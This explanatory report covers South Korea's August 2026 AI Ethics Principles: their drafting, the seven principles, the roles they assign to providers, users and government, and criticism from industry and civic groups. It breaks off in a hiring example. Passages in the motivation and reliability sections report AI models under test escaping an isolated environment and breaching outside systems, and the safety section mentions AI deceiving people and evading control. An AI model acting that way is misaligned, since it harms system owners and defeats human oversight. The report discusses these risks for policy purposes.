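# South Korea's 2026 National AI Ethics Principles and the Objections to Them

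## What did South Korea approve in August 2026?

In August 2026, the South Korean government adopted the Republic of Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles (the Principles), a voluntary national standard for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). Their legal basis is Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Principles succeed the "human-centred" AI ethics standards of December 2020 (the 2020 Standards). They carry no legal penalties and apply in all fields to companies that build AI, its users, public bodies and civil society.

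The full text, the joint ministries' *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), gives an English name for each value and principle:

- three values: human dignity, the common good of society, and sustainability;
- seven principles: human-centeredness, privacy protection, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability, and transparency.

The values describe what people, society and humanity should aim for. The principles are common standards for putting those values into practice at every stage of an AI system's life, from planning to disposal. Values or principles may conflict in a real case. The ministries declined to rank them in advance and instead recommend that the parties concerned look for a balance that fits the situation.

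Four terms from the principles recur in the debate about them. An "AI actor" is any person or organisation involved in the life of an AI system. A "provider" plans, develops, supplies or operates such a system, and a "user" uses one, at home or at work. A company that sells one AI product and uses another in its own offices is both. An "affected person" is anyone whose safety, rights, duties or opportunities an AI system may affect. A job applicant whose application an employer screens with AI is an affected person, even if the applicant has never used the software.

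The principles are 20 sentences long. Most of the 23-page document is an annex that explains each sentence and suggests roles for providers, for users, and for government and society. The ministries cautioned against reading the annex as widening the scope of the principles or adding new duties.

### The approval and its dates

The 12th Science and Technology Ministers' Meeting, a cross-government body, approved the principles. The Korea Times' *Korea expands autonomous driving AI tests* (2026) names Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, as the meeting's chair. The ministers conducted the meeting in writing, according to Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *정부, AI 산업·일상 확산 속도…자율주행 실증·윤리원칙 마련*, a report for the news site ZDNet Korea. At the same meeting, they also approved a roadmap for testing and commercialising self-driving AI and a strategy for start-ups that grow out of advanced research.

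Accounts differ on the day of the approval. The document is dated Friday 21 August 2026, and the government announced it on Monday 24 August. Park (2026), in *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'*, a guide to the text on a Korean forum for software developers, puts the decision on 21 August. Kim and an editorial in the trade newspaper Electronic Times, *AI윤리, 정의로운 활용 첫걸음이다* (2026), put the written meeting on 24 August.

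The ministry's own statement is the best guide to the approval date. MLex's *South Korea to spur self-driving tech development, adopts AI ethics principles* (2026), a regulatory news service's summary of that statement, places the approval on Monday, 24 August. Park wrote more than a week later and may have followed the date on the cover. The ministries therefore probably dated the text 21 August, and ministers approved it and the government announced it on 24 August. The approval date remains somewhat uncertain because the meeting was held in writing, and ministers may have returned their approvals over several days. The difference has no legal consequence.

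### The institutions and the law

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), or the Science Ministry, leads South Korea's AI policy. It drafted the Principles, presented them for approval, and will produce the guidance that follows them. At the announcement, Bae Kyung-hoon, who heads the ministry and is also a deputy prime minister, presented the Principles as a way to support the AI industry rather than slow it down. In Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles*, he argues that faster innovation is compatible with a safe, trustworthy environment for AI.

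The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state policy institute, drafted the text with the ministry. The two bodies published a first draft in May 2026 and a second in August, and took comments from companies, civic groups, academics and the public while drafting. KISDI also runs the AI ethics website that hosts the final text.

The Principles take their authority from the AI Basic Act. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, according to Soyoung Choi in *Shaping AI*, a workshop report for the Goethe-Institut in Seoul. It was promulgated on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English edition of the statute (KLRI, 2025). Much of the Act promotes the industry. In KLRI's table of contents for the amended version, the third chapter includes articles on research institutes, industrial clusters, data centres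 and expansion abroad. The fourth chapter covers AI ethics and trustworthiness, beginning with Article 27. The Act also imposes binding duties on some AI companies, with extra duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used where life, safety or basic rights are at stake. Those duties apply whether or not a company follows the Principles.

### Why the government wanted a new text

The government gave two kinds of reason for replacing the 2020 Standards, one of which was the growing capability of AI models. According to Park, the official briefing material cites incidents that AI developers disclosed themselves. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic limited the release of a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Between April and July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside computer systems during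 safety evaluations. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A configuration error led Anthropic's models to treat real systems as simulated targets.

The other reason was concern about AI's effects on everyday life. The briefing lists worries about surveillance at work, excessive reliance on AI, privacy and biased recommendations, along with disputes over jobs and copyright. Choi Woo-seok, the Science Ministry official in charge of AI safety and trust support, linked these worries to the government's wish to see AI used widely. On 14 August, Choi argued that the country had to ease public concern before it could use AI well (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026, *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*).

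The principles also had an administrative motive, because ministries, agencies and individual sectors had each accumulated their own AI guidelines and it had become unclear how these related to each other. Digital Today, a technology news site, described the May draft as an overarching frame of reference meant to deal with that confusion.

### What a soft norm is

Officials call the Principles a "soft norm", meaning a published standard that the government asks people to follow without attaching a legal penalty. Lee Jin-su, who directs AI policy planning at the Science Ministry, said at the August forum that a law is a hard norm and ethics principles are a soft one, according to Kim Mi-jeong (2026), *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야"*. A provider that breaches a duty under the AI Basic Act breaks the law, but regulators cannot punish a provider for disregarding the Principles unless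 the same conduct also violates a statute.

The joint ministries describe the Principles in the preamble as a self-regulatory norm that has no binding force and does not replace legislation. They recommend that all members of society respect the Principles and put them into practice. A company therefore cannot answer a legal claim by pointing to its compliance with the Principles, and a person who suffers harm cannot sue on the Principles alone.

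The Principles are a soft norm, issued although a binding law is already in force. Kim Kyung-man, head of the ministry's AI policy office, said in Choi Hyo-kyung's report that society also needs a minimum standard everyone can agree on to enjoy the benefits of AI and limit its side effects. Choi Woo-seok argued in Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026) that the government will not need additional regulation if people follow the Principles properly. This reassures companies, but it also implies that poor compliance could strengthen the case for new rules.

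Although there is no penalty for violating the Principles, the preamble makes them the basis for ethical standards and guidelines in particular fields. A hospital or a bank may therefore first encounter the Principles through a guideline for its own sector. The government also commits to preparing the policies and institutions needed to build the Principles into AI development and use, and to reviewing the text regularly.

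The Science Ministry plans to follow the Principles with more practical material: an explanatory guide with worked cases, teaching materials for different audiences, and a self-checklist of questions that a company can use to check itself against the Principles. At the forum in August, officials scheduled the guide for the second half of 2026.

### Who objected, and when

Criticism came on two occasions, ten days apart. On 24 August, the day of the announcement, experts told a newspaper that the Principles lacked legal force and specific standards. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who heads Gachon University's centre for AI and data policy. Choi called the text a declaration of values with no sanctions behind it and expected its effect to depend on how each sector put it into practice. But in an earlier version of the article,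 *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (Lee, 2026), Choi also warned that treating the Principles as overly prescriptive could undermine their practical value, since ethical questions differ so much between services and industries. An unnamed industry official was more dismissive, telling the newspaper that companies developing AI already had to do most of what is in the Principles.

The objections from named industry representatives came before the announcement, at a public forum on 14 August that the Science Ministry and KISDI held in a Seoul hotel to discuss the second draft. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the internet company Kakao, welcomed a national standard but objected to including training-data disclosure in the transparency principle. Such disclosure means telling others what material an AI model learned from and how the developer used it. Lawmakers had not yet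 settled that question, and Kim Kyung-hoon feared that a passage in the Principles would influence their decision, Money Today reported. Kim Hyun-joo of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association said that small firms rarely have staff who specialise in AI ethics and would need a detailed guide and somewhere to ask questions.

Civic groups at the same forum wanted stronger rights for affected people. Lee Ji-eun of the campaign group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy asked for a text grounded in human rights. According to Kim Mi-jeong's account of the forum, Lee argued that affected people should be told when AI is involved, take part in decisions and be able to object when harm occurs. Hong Yoon-hee, who chairs the disability organisation Muui, thought the draft's treatment of disabled people and minorities had improved, but that the word "inclusiveness" could suggest a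 favour to them rather than a right.

All of these speakers were commenting on a draft, not the approved text. The passage that worried Kakao remains in some form in the annex to the final version, where the joint ministries ask providers that use copyrighted or other protected material in training or in products to supply necessary information about its source and use.

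## How were the Principles written, and what changed from earlier versions?

Work on the Principles began in December 2025. The starting point was the 2020 Standards, which the Science Ministry and KISDI had also prepared.

### The 2020 Standards

South Korea had one official set of AI ethics principles before 2020. The Korea Communications Commission, then the broadcasting regulator, issued it with KISDI in November 2019, as the law firm Shin & Kim (2020) noted in a client newsletter, *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표*. International bodies were writing similar texts at the time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019, and South Korea actively helped draft it.

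The Science Ministry and KISDI published a draft of the 2020 Standards on 27 November 2020 and held a public hearing on 7 December. On 23 December, less than four weeks after publishing the draft, they presented the final text to a presidential committee on the "fourth industrial revolution", according to the ministry's press release, *사람이 중심이 되는 인공지능(AI) 윤리기준* (2020).

The 2020 Standards have two tiers. The upper tier has three principles: human dignity, the public good of society, and the "purposiveness" of technology, meaning that technology should serve the human ends people develop it for. The lower tier has ten requirements, which the business newspaper Asia Economy listed in English when the draft came out: human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, prohibition of infringement (AI should not harm people), publicness, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency.

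*Human-centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the guidelines' aims as laying a foundation for public discussion of AI ethics and securing trust in the technology. Compliance was voluntary, but Shin & Kim advised companies to pay attention to the guidelines because they set goals for AI development across the country. Companies made a similar point about the Principles in 2026.

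The 2020 Standards already addressed users. The ministry's press release says that government, public bodies, companies and users should all follow them, from development through to use. User responsibility was therefore not new in 2026, although Money Today presented it as a notable feature of the Principles. The Principles do spell it out in more detail. Park counts 126 suggested roles in the annex, of which 41 are for providers, 36 for users and 49 for government and society.

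### Why the government revised them

The ministry argued mainly that the technology had changed. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, had become common since 2020. Companies had also begun to offer agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. As a result, people relied more on AI to find information and make decisions, according to Money Today's report on the August draft.

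The spread of generative AI had also led to disputes over plagiarism and the use of AI in hiring and staff evaluation, adding to wider worries about workplace monitoring, copyright and overreliance. The ministry said in a statement on 24 August that there was a growing public debate about how much judgement people should leave to AI (quoted in Jeong Hyeon-jeong, 2026, *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*).

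The government's briefing also cited incidents in 2026 in which models being tested reached external systems. According to Park, the developers published their reports on these incidents in late July, more than seven months after the revision began. So they cannot have prompted the revision, although they may have influenced the August draft.

The government also had legal and administrative reasons to revise the 2020 Standards. They predate the AI Basic Act, and ministries had continued to issue their own texts. On 3 November 2025, a month before work on the revision started, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety announced six AI ethics principles for the public sector, as reported in Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025). A public body that wanted to use AI then had to reconcile two sets of government principles, in addition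 to any guidelines for its own field.

The Principles are now meant to be the basis for such guidelines, but they set no deadline for ministries to align existing ones with them, so some of the overlap may last for years.

### The first draft

From December 2025 to April 2026, the Science Ministry and KISDI reviewed comparable texts from South Korea and abroad, according to Asia Economy's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled*. They also convened an advisory group of specialists in AI technology, law, institutions and philosophy. Digital Today reports that a nine-member committee discussed the text's direction and main issues, and an eight-member working group drafted it. The two groups met seven times, together or separately, and also commented in writing.

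The ministry separately asked industry for its views at this stage to make the draft easier to apply. Digital Today mentions no similar consultation with civic groups, so companies may have had a say in the text before civic groups did, although the advisory group's membership could have partly offset this.

The ministry announced the first draft on 28 May 2026 and took comments through KISDI's AI ethics website from 29 May to 8 July. Ryu Je-myeong, the second vice minister, said the ministry wanted the text to win social acceptance and become a global benchmark.

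The draft had three values and six principles. Digital Today summarises the values as follows:

- **Human dignity:** people should keep their agency and freedom of choice whenever someone develops or uses AI, and nobody should treat them merely as a means.
- **The common good of society:** the benefits of AI should reach society as a whole and support its sustainability, rather than go to a few people or groups.
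- **Technological trustworthiness:** those responsible should identify and assess risks and long-term effects in advance, and keep managing them afterwards.

The six principles were human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety, and transparency. The values and principles overlapped. Freedom of choice came under both human dignity and human autonomy, and sustainability was both a principle and part of the common good. A company reading the draft could reasonably have asked how a value differed from a principle.

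### The second draft and the final text

The public consultation produced 116 written opinions. The ministry and KISDI revised the text and presented a second draft at the Seoul forum on 14 August, which already had the three values and seven principles of the final version. According to Choi Hyo-kyung's report, Kim Kyung-man of the Science Ministry told the forum that broad participation in setting the standard mattered more than its exact content, and that the standard should change with the times.

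The final text is dated 21 August, one week after the forum, which left little time for further changes. On the day of the forum, MLex's *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles* (2026) already described the second draft as final. The first draft, by contrast, had been open for comment for about six weeks.

Money Today reports that industry, civil society, academia and the general public gave 153 opinions over the whole process, 37 more than the number of written opinions on the first draft. The additional opinions may have come from the forum, the earlier exercise with industry, or both. Press reports do not break down either figure by type of contributor, so it is unclear whether companies or civic groups sent more comments.

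| Version | Upper tier | Lower tier | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Standards, 23 December 2020 | Three principles: human dignity; public good of society; purposiveness of technology | Ten requirements: human rights; privacy; diversity; prohibition of infringement; publicness; solidarity; data management; accountability; safety; transparency | Draft on 27 November 2020; public hearing on 7 December |
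| First draft, 28 May 2026 | Three values: human dignity; common good of society; technological trustworthiness | Six principles: human autonomy; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; sustainability; safety; transparency | Comments from 29 May to 8 July; 116 written opinions |
| Second draft, 14 August 2026 | Three values: human dignity; common good of society; sustainability | Seven principles: human-centeredness; privacy protection; fairness and inclusiveness; accountability; safety; reliability; transparency | Public forum on 14 August |
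| The Principles, dated 21 August 2026 | Same three values as the second draft | Same seven principles as the second draft | 153 opinions over the whole process |

### What changed between versions

Human dignity and the common good (or "public good") are in the upper tier of all four versions, but the meaning of dignity has changed. In the draft of the 2020 Standards, as Shin & Kim summarise it, dignity largely meant protection: human beings have a value that machines cannot replace, so AI must not harm their lives or their physical and mental health. In the final Principles, the joint ministries describe people as the masters of their own lives, who judge and choose for themselves and can take part in shared decisions about AI. Protection from physical and mental harm now comes under the safety principle.

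The third value in the upper tier changed twice, from purposiveness to trustworthiness and then to sustainability. Purposiveness and trustworthiness are qualities of a technology, while sustainability concerns the conditions in which present and future generations live. The change gives the values a clearer order, with dignity corresponding to the individual, the common good to society, and sustainability to humanity. The preamble sorts the problems AI raises into the same three levels. This may be why the drafters made the change, but press reports of the August draft give no official explanation.

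The final text raised sustainability from a principle to an aim, but only principles come with specific sentences and suggested roles. The preamble mentions the burden that AI places on resources and the environment, but none of the 20 sentences deals with it, and none of the roles in the annex includes measuring or reducing the energy a provider's systems use. A company that runs data centres therefore has no specific task that follows from the sustainability aim. The first draft may have been more specific, since it treated sustainability as a principle, but press reports give only the heading.

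The final text keeps the content of technological trustworthiness but divides it among several headings. Preparation for risks comes under safety, continuous performance checks under reliability, and attention to long-term effects under sustainability. The Korean name of the reliability principle, 신뢰성, can also mean "trustworthiness", so the value in the first draft and the principle in the second may be closer than their English names suggest.

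The second draft made reliability a principle separate from safety. The distinction is useful because an AI system can perform badly without injuring anyone, for example by giving poor search results. Under the reliability principle, AI actors should also keep systems within their intended purpose and permitted authority. This provision fits the July disclosures about models under test, but neither Choi Hyo-kyung nor Money Today reports why reliability became a separate principle.

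The addition of accountability as a principle is the only change that press reports link directly to the consultation. According to Choi Hyo-kyung, the ministry added it after taking account of the 116 written opinions. Accountability had been one of the ten requirements of 2020, but the first draft, in May, did not list it as a principle. The change matters to affected people because the final text places its sentence on remedies for harm under accountability.

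Data management, another of the ten requirements of 2020, no longer has its own heading. The Principles cover data in several places instead, including passages on the use of personal information, bias in training data and the sources of protected works.

### Which requests from the forum appear in the final text

Neither draft was available in full, so they cannot be compared line by line with the final text. Press reports of the forum record what speakers asked for, and those requests can be checked against the final text. A match does not prove that a speaker brought about a change, because the wording may already have been in the second draft. A request's absence does show that the ministries did not adopt it in the final text.

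The clearest example of a rejected request concerns the word "inclusiveness". According to Kim Mi-jeong's account of the forum, Hong Yoon-hee of the disability organisation Muui proposed replacing 포용성, the Korean term in the draft, with 포함성, a more neutral word for inclusion, or naming accessibility in the principle. The heading remains "fairness and inclusiveness", but the principle largely meets the second request because it asks AI actors to work towards access for everyone, and the annex labels that sentence "accessibility".

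Civic groups also asked the government to support the collection of data about disabled people and minorities, which companies have little commercial reason to gather. The annex acknowledges that AI may make more errors about groups whose experience is poorly represented in the data, but it does not suggest that the government should build datasets about these groups.

Lee Ji-eun of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wanted companies to set up independent internal audits of the social effects of their AI. The roles for providers don't include such an audit, but the final text does contain wording on notice, objections and remedies, which Lee had also requested.

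Yoon Myung, secretary general of the consumer group Consumers Korea, proposed that government, companies and consumers work out together how to apply the Principles in each sector. The Principles encourage cooperation in general terms but create no body or procedure for it.

Industry also had mixed results. The passage on training data stayed in the annex despite Kakao's objection. Kakao's Kim Kyung-hoon also suggested connecting the Principles to the self-checklist, public discussions and impact assessments, so that problems companies find in practice would lead to revisions. The joint ministries do not mention impact assessments or explain how companies' experience would feed into their regular reviews of the text.

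Kim Hyun-joo of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association had asked for a guide and an online advice service for smaller firms. Kim said that companies mostly want to know whether the rules cover their service and how they would be affected, and rarely ask what an individual legal provision means. The ministry's planned guide may meet part of that need. The Principles do not mention an advice service and contain no separate provisions for small companies, apart from the general rule that more powerful actors should bear more responsibility.

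## What do the seven principles ask of providers, users and government?

The principles are brief, so anyone applying them needs the annex. It repeats each of their 20 sentences with a short label, a paragraph of explanation and a table of roles. Each table has one row for providers, one for users, and one for "government and society". The roles are general because they have to suit every field, and the joint ministries leave finer detail to the planned self-checklist and to sector guidelines. The annex lists 127 roles. Park counted 126, probably by treating two almost identical entries for government and society under bias as one.

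### Who the roles are for

The joint ministries took their definitions of AI and AI systems from the AI Basic Act. They count model development and testing as part of a system's life cycle, so the Principles apply to a model before its release.

Providers include the company whose name is on the product, firms that prepare training data, and firms that run systems other companies built.

The principles define affected persons but give them no row in the role tables. The definition is broad, covering individuals and organisations, direct and indirect effects, and effects that have yet to happen. Others are responsible for most of the tasks that would protect affected persons. The list for users includes a few tasks that an affected person would carry out, such as asking for an explanation.

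The category "government and society" is also loose, covering ministries, public bodies, the press, academics and civic groups. Only five of its 50 entries mention the press, academics or civic groups. Others specify the public sector, but many don't specify anyone, so it is hard to tell whether a ministry or a university should act on them.

### The three values

The values do not assign tasks to anyone. Human dignity includes the idea that AI can widen people's opportunities to judge and choose. The common good means that AI should increase social trust and shared interests as well as improve individual lives. The ministries leave the definition of the common interest to public debate, which is open to anyone. Sustainability covers democracy, peace and international cooperation as well as the environment and future generations.

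### How the principles are worded

The labels in the annex give the subject of each sentence:

| Principle | Subject of each sentence |
|---|---|
| Human-centeredness | Agency; controllability; overreliance |
| Privacy protection | Intrusion into private life; personal data; control over one's own data |
| Fairness and inclusiveness | Bias; accessibility; participation |
| Accountability | Clear responsibilities; remedies for harm; proportional responsibility |
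| Safety | Safe design and use; active safeguards; social and systemic risks |
| Reliability | Performance standards; operation within purpose; stable operation |
| Transparency | Transparency; explainability |

Nineteen of the 20 sentences begin with "AI actors", so in theory they apply equally to a software company, a school pupil and a ministry. The remaining sentence, on proportional responsibility, applies to actors with great influence.

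The verbs differ in strength. AI actors only "endeavour" to do something in eight sentences, including all three on fairness and inclusiveness. None of the sentences on privacy or safety is qualified this way. Only one sentence, on minimum performance, uses the Korean form for "must". These differences have no legal effect because the whole text is voluntary, but they may indicate where the drafters expected results rather than just effort.

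### Human-centeredness

AI should support people's judgement and choices, and strengthen their creativity and ability to solve problems. The main concern is that a service could manipulate people by exploiting their anxiety or lack of information, or by distorting the available options, to push them towards a particular decision. Providers should not design services that do this, and users should not use AI to manipulate others. The government should teach people what AI can and cannot do, in ways that suit different groups.

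Under the controllability principle, AI actors should define the AI's role and make human intervention possible where necessary. The joint ministries accept that people can no longer easily supervise every step of a complex system or review each decision, but they can limit what the AI does, monitor it and intervene when needed. Providers should build in a way to check, restrict or stop the system. Users should know which parts of the work remain theirs. Public bodies that use AI for important decisions need criteria and procedures for human review. The right amount of control depends on the system's purpose and its effect on people, so a company may follow the principle without having a person approve every output.

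The ministries blame overreliance on product design as well as users' habits, since some services make their output hard to check. Under the principles, providers should look for features that encourage dependence and change them if necessary. Users should remember that an AI's answers may reflect the user's own preferences. The government should keep studying how heavy use of AI affects learning, creativity and judgement.

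### Privacy protection

An AI system can combine scattered information to infer things a person never disclosed, so the sentence on surveillance and other intrusions covers inference as well as tracking. Under this principle, providers should check at the design stage whether someone could use a system to track people. Users should not enter other people's private conversations, photographs, voice recordings or locations into an AI in ways that invade their privacy. The government should revise the relevant laws and monitor actual practice.

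The principles apply two familiar ideas from data protection: process personal data only for a set purpose, and process no more than that purpose needs. Providers should add protections such as limits on access and pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers. Users should leave unnecessary personal details out of what they enter into AI systems. Public bodies should strictly examine whether they need to process personal data and, if so, how much.

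People should also be able to decide how others use information about them. Providers need to explain how they process personal data and offer a way to correct or delete it. Users that are organisations and use AI to process other people's data should set up a procedure for those people to find out what happens to their data and exercise their rights. The government should help people whose age, disability, language or digital skills make it difficult to exercise these rights. It should also develop standards that reconcile the rights with legitimate uses of data, such as research and journalism in the public interest.

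### Fairness and inclusiveness

The joint ministries concede that bias is hard to remove completely, and that whether it leads to discrimination depends on the context. The sentence on bias therefore calls for efforts to prevent unjust discrimination. Providers should check data, algorithms and outputs during development, and watch for repeated disadvantages to the same group once the system is running. Users should be alert to bias in the results they act on. The government should investigate discrimination in areas that strongly affect people's lives, including public services, employment, welfare, education, finance and policing.

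Equal access to AI means that cost, equipment, digital skills or product design should not unfairly exclude anyone. It does not mean equal results for everyone. When planning and improving a product, providers should consult people who may find it difficult to use. Users should not unfairly restrict other people's access. The government should set accessibility standards and support people with less access.

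The sentence on participation recognises a right of all stakeholders to take part in discussions about how society develops and uses AI. In the annex, the ministries interpret this right narrowly, as a chance to give an opinion and have it considered. It does not entitle every stakeholder to help develop a particular system. Providers should find out what affected people think and try to act on it. Users should listen to the people their use of AI affects. The government should create procedures for public debate and help people who are often left out take part.

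### Accountability

One company may collect the data for an AI product, another train the model, and a third build a service around it. If something goes wrong, each can blame the others, and the system's autonomy makes the cause harder to trace. Under the principles, every AI actor should therefore know its role and responsibilities. Providers should record important decisions and changes, and agree with their partners who is responsible for what. They should also take steps to stop people from using their products for purposes such as disinformation, theft of trade secrets and sexual images of people who have not consented. Users should not shift their responsibility onto the AI. A public body that buys or outsources an AI system remains responsible for it.

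When harm occurs, AI actors should establish who is responsible and ensure that victims receive an effective remedy. Providers should correct the fault and give victims a quick way to ask for help. Users should report harm to others and supply information that helps explain it. The government should provide the necessary institutions and tell people which remedies are available. The joint ministries recognise that an investigation may have several stages but still want remedies to be timely.

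Actors with more AI capability, resources and influence should also take on more responsibility. A provider with large amounts of data, many skilled staff or strong market power should examine its effects on society more broadly than a small firm would, and act on what it finds. Users should consider the scale of their AI use. Internationally, the preamble calls on states and companies with greater AI resources to accept matching responsibility, and the government should promote cooperation between countries so that benefits and burdens do not fall unevenly.

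The Principles do not define a powerful actor by revenue, number of users, computing power or any other threshold, so companies must judge for themselves how much more they should do. That can be difficult because a company's influence varies from one relationship to another. A bank that buys an AI model from a foreign developer may have great influence over its customers but very little over the developer.

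### Safety

Safety has 21 suggested roles, more than any other principle. Its first sentence concerns harm to life, body and mental health, and damage to property. The joint ministries give several examples:

- a self-driving car that fails to recognise a person or an obstacle;
- an error in a medical AI's assessment of a patient;
- a malfunction in an AI that controls industrial equipment;
- a conversational AI that repeatedly gives a person harmful or inappropriate answers.

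Harm can also be psychological, as in the example of conversational AI, where it may build up over many exchanges without an obvious malfunction. Property damage means losses from the operation of an AI system, excluding violations of intellectual property or trade secrets. Under the principles, providers should study the setting in which people will use a system and reduce the risks in the design. Users should take particular care when a result could affect someone's health or property. The government should set safety standards and testing arrangements that suit each field.

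Safeguards should match the level of risk, which depends on what a system is for, where it operates, and how serious the possible harm is. A system that controls a chemical plant needs many more safeguards than a spelling checker. People can also create risks by using a system for the wrong purpose, bypassing its safeguards, or attacking it from outside.

Providers should prepare for errors, attacks and foreseeable misuse, and keep checking whether people can easily bypass the safeguards. They should also design systems so that nobody can use them to degrade human dignity, for example by producing sexual images of people without their consent. Users should not disable or bypass safeguards, and should report any dangers they discover. The government should arrange for agencies and companies to share information and cooperate when a serious accident occurs. The Principles have no scale of risk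 levels, so each provider decides how risky its own system is unless a law or sector guideline supplies a scale.

The last sentence on safety addresses risks to society as a whole, naming public safety and the distortion of public opinion and collective decisions. In the annex, the joint ministries add mass disinformation, advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. They also warn of what researchers often call "loss of control", in which more autonomous AI could deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread itself regardless of what people intend.

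Providers should estimate how likely these risks are and how much damage they could do, and prepare ways to prevent, limit or respond to them. They should begin checking during development for misuse that could cause large-scale harm. Users who foresee harm to society should limit their use of the system, and they should report serious abuse or abnormal behaviour. The government should monitor risks to infrastructure and cybersecurity, and help agencies to detect new risks early.

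The roles provide less help with deception and loss of control than with ordinary misuse. The ministries do not suggest how a provider might test a model for deception, or what it should do if the model fails. The independent research they propose under this sentence is about AI's influence over public opinion, and none of the roles specifically involves outside experts checking whether models deceive people or evade control.

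### Reliability

AI actors must set a minimum performance standard for a system and ensure the system meets it under its intended conditions of use. The standard depends on the system's purpose and context. The joint ministries point out that the same margin of error may be acceptable in a convenience feature but unacceptable where rights or safety are at stake. For example, an error rate of one in ten would be a nuisance in a music app but could be fatal in a medical system that reads X-rays.

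Providers should define the performance a system needs, decide how to measure it, and check the system during development. They should also identify the conditions under which the system performs as required, and reflect those limits in its scope and terms of use. Users should compare an AI's results with other information before making an important decision. The government should develop technical standards and evaluation methods for different fields. In fields without such standards, providers set the minimum performance themselves and judge whether they have met it.

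Under the next sentence, AI actors should try to keep a system within its intended purpose and permitted authority. This matters especially for agents that can open files, send messages or run code. Providers should control what a system can access and do, and be able to detect and respond to any departure from those limits. Users should not use a system outside its permitted scope. If the system itself exceeds that scope, they should stop relying on it and report the problem. The government should check that AI systems with major effects on the public stay within their limits. The ministries do not expect anyone to predict everything an AI will do.

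The test incidents of 2026 illustrate why providers need both limits and a way to detect failures. OpenAI had isolated its models, but according to Park, they got out through an undisclosed flaw in the test infrastructure. The company therefore also needed a way to notice the breach and respond. In Anthropic's case, better checks on the models' access before the test might have caught the configuration error.

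Conditions in everyday use often differ from those in development, since users may enter unexpected data or use the system in an unusual way. AI actors should therefore try to keep a system stable under varied conditions, and monitor it for as long as it is in use. This standard is weaker than the one for minimum performance, which "must" be maintained, though only under intended conditions. Providers should find the cause of any decline and correct it. Users should check results that look very different from normal. The government should monitor AI in the public sector and make sure that public bodies fix any problems.

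### Transparency

AI actors should tell stakeholders, in easily understood terms, that AI is in use, how extensively, and what its limits are. Stakeholders include people affected by the AI as well as its users. The amount of detail may vary with the system's effects and the recipient's needs. Companies that share responsibility for a system should give each other the information they need. Providers should also supply necessary information about protected works used in training, the item Kakao objected to.

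Users should read the information they receive and ask for more if it is not enough. When they share work made with AI, they should also say so, depending on the context and likely impact. Public bodies should publish what they use AI for and which office is in charge.

According to the sentence on explainability, AI actors should share, and try to understand, the criteria behind an AI's judgements and the level of risk. The more serious the effect on a person, the fuller the explanation should be. Providers should give the person a way to request an explanation and obtain the information needed for an objection or review. Users should understand the criteria before relying on AI for an important decision. The government should set standards for the scope and form of explanations. Journalists and academics should check information about AI's risks so that what the public hears neither exaggerates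 nor downplays them.

### What users take on

The Principles address users more than a code for developers would. They also cover the government, and an Electronic Times editorial considered this breadth significant. Most of the 36 user roles involve checking an AI's output, avoiding uses that harm others, or reporting faults. Users should also exercise their rights, for example by asking a provider to delete their personal data.

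Including users makes practical sense because providers cannot control everything that happens after they release a product. A user may paste a colleague's medical records into a chatbot, or act on a wrong answer without checking it. But a provider could point to the user's list when its own product fails. Users could reply that the annex also treats overreliance as a result of poor design and makes providers responsible for correcting it.

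Individuals and organisations also share a single list of tasks, although a bank can affect far more people than a teenager can and has staff to carry out checks. Proportional responsibility reduces this difficulty, since users should accept responsibility in line with their role and influence. The planned self-checklist could separate the two groups more clearly.

### When principles conflict

Some of the principles will conflict in practice. A provider that monitors its system closely may improve safety but may also have to record what users do. A company testing a system for bias against disabled people may need data about disability, which it would otherwise avoid collecting for privacy reasons.

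The joint ministries reasonably chose not to rank the principles, because the text covers every field and a fixed order would produce bad results in some of them. If privacy always came before safety, for example, a hospital might be unable to examine the records it needs to find out why a diagnostic system failed.

But the Principles leave the parties to find a balance with no procedure, no one to settle disagreements, and no default if they fail to agree. The party with the most information, often the provider, is then likely to decide. Two companies could also reach opposite conclusions on the same question and both claim to follow the Principles. Under the annex, safeguards and explanations should increase with the seriousness of the possible effects. This helps a company judge when to do more, but not which principle should give way when two conflict.

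### An example: screening job applicants

Money Today listed the use of AI in hiring among the issues behind the revision, and officials still raise it. At a conference in Seoul in December 2026, Shin Hee-sun of the South Korean Foreign Ministry pointed to the risks of automated hiring. Shin warned that as machines become more autonomous, it could be harder to establish who is responsible for harm, according to Kumar (2026), in *EU, Korea call for stronger human rights safeguards in AI era*.

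Suppose a software vendor sells a tool that scores job applications, and an employer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The employer rejects an applicant who received a low score. The vendor is a provider, the employer is a user, and the applicant is an affected person. If the employer had helped train the tool on its own hiring records, it would also be a provider.

| Party | Before use | During screening | After the rejection |
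|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Check data and scores for bias; set minimum performance; explain the tool's limits | Monitor performance; look for groups that repeatedly receive low scores | Supply the criteria and main grounds; offer a way to request an explanation; correct faults |
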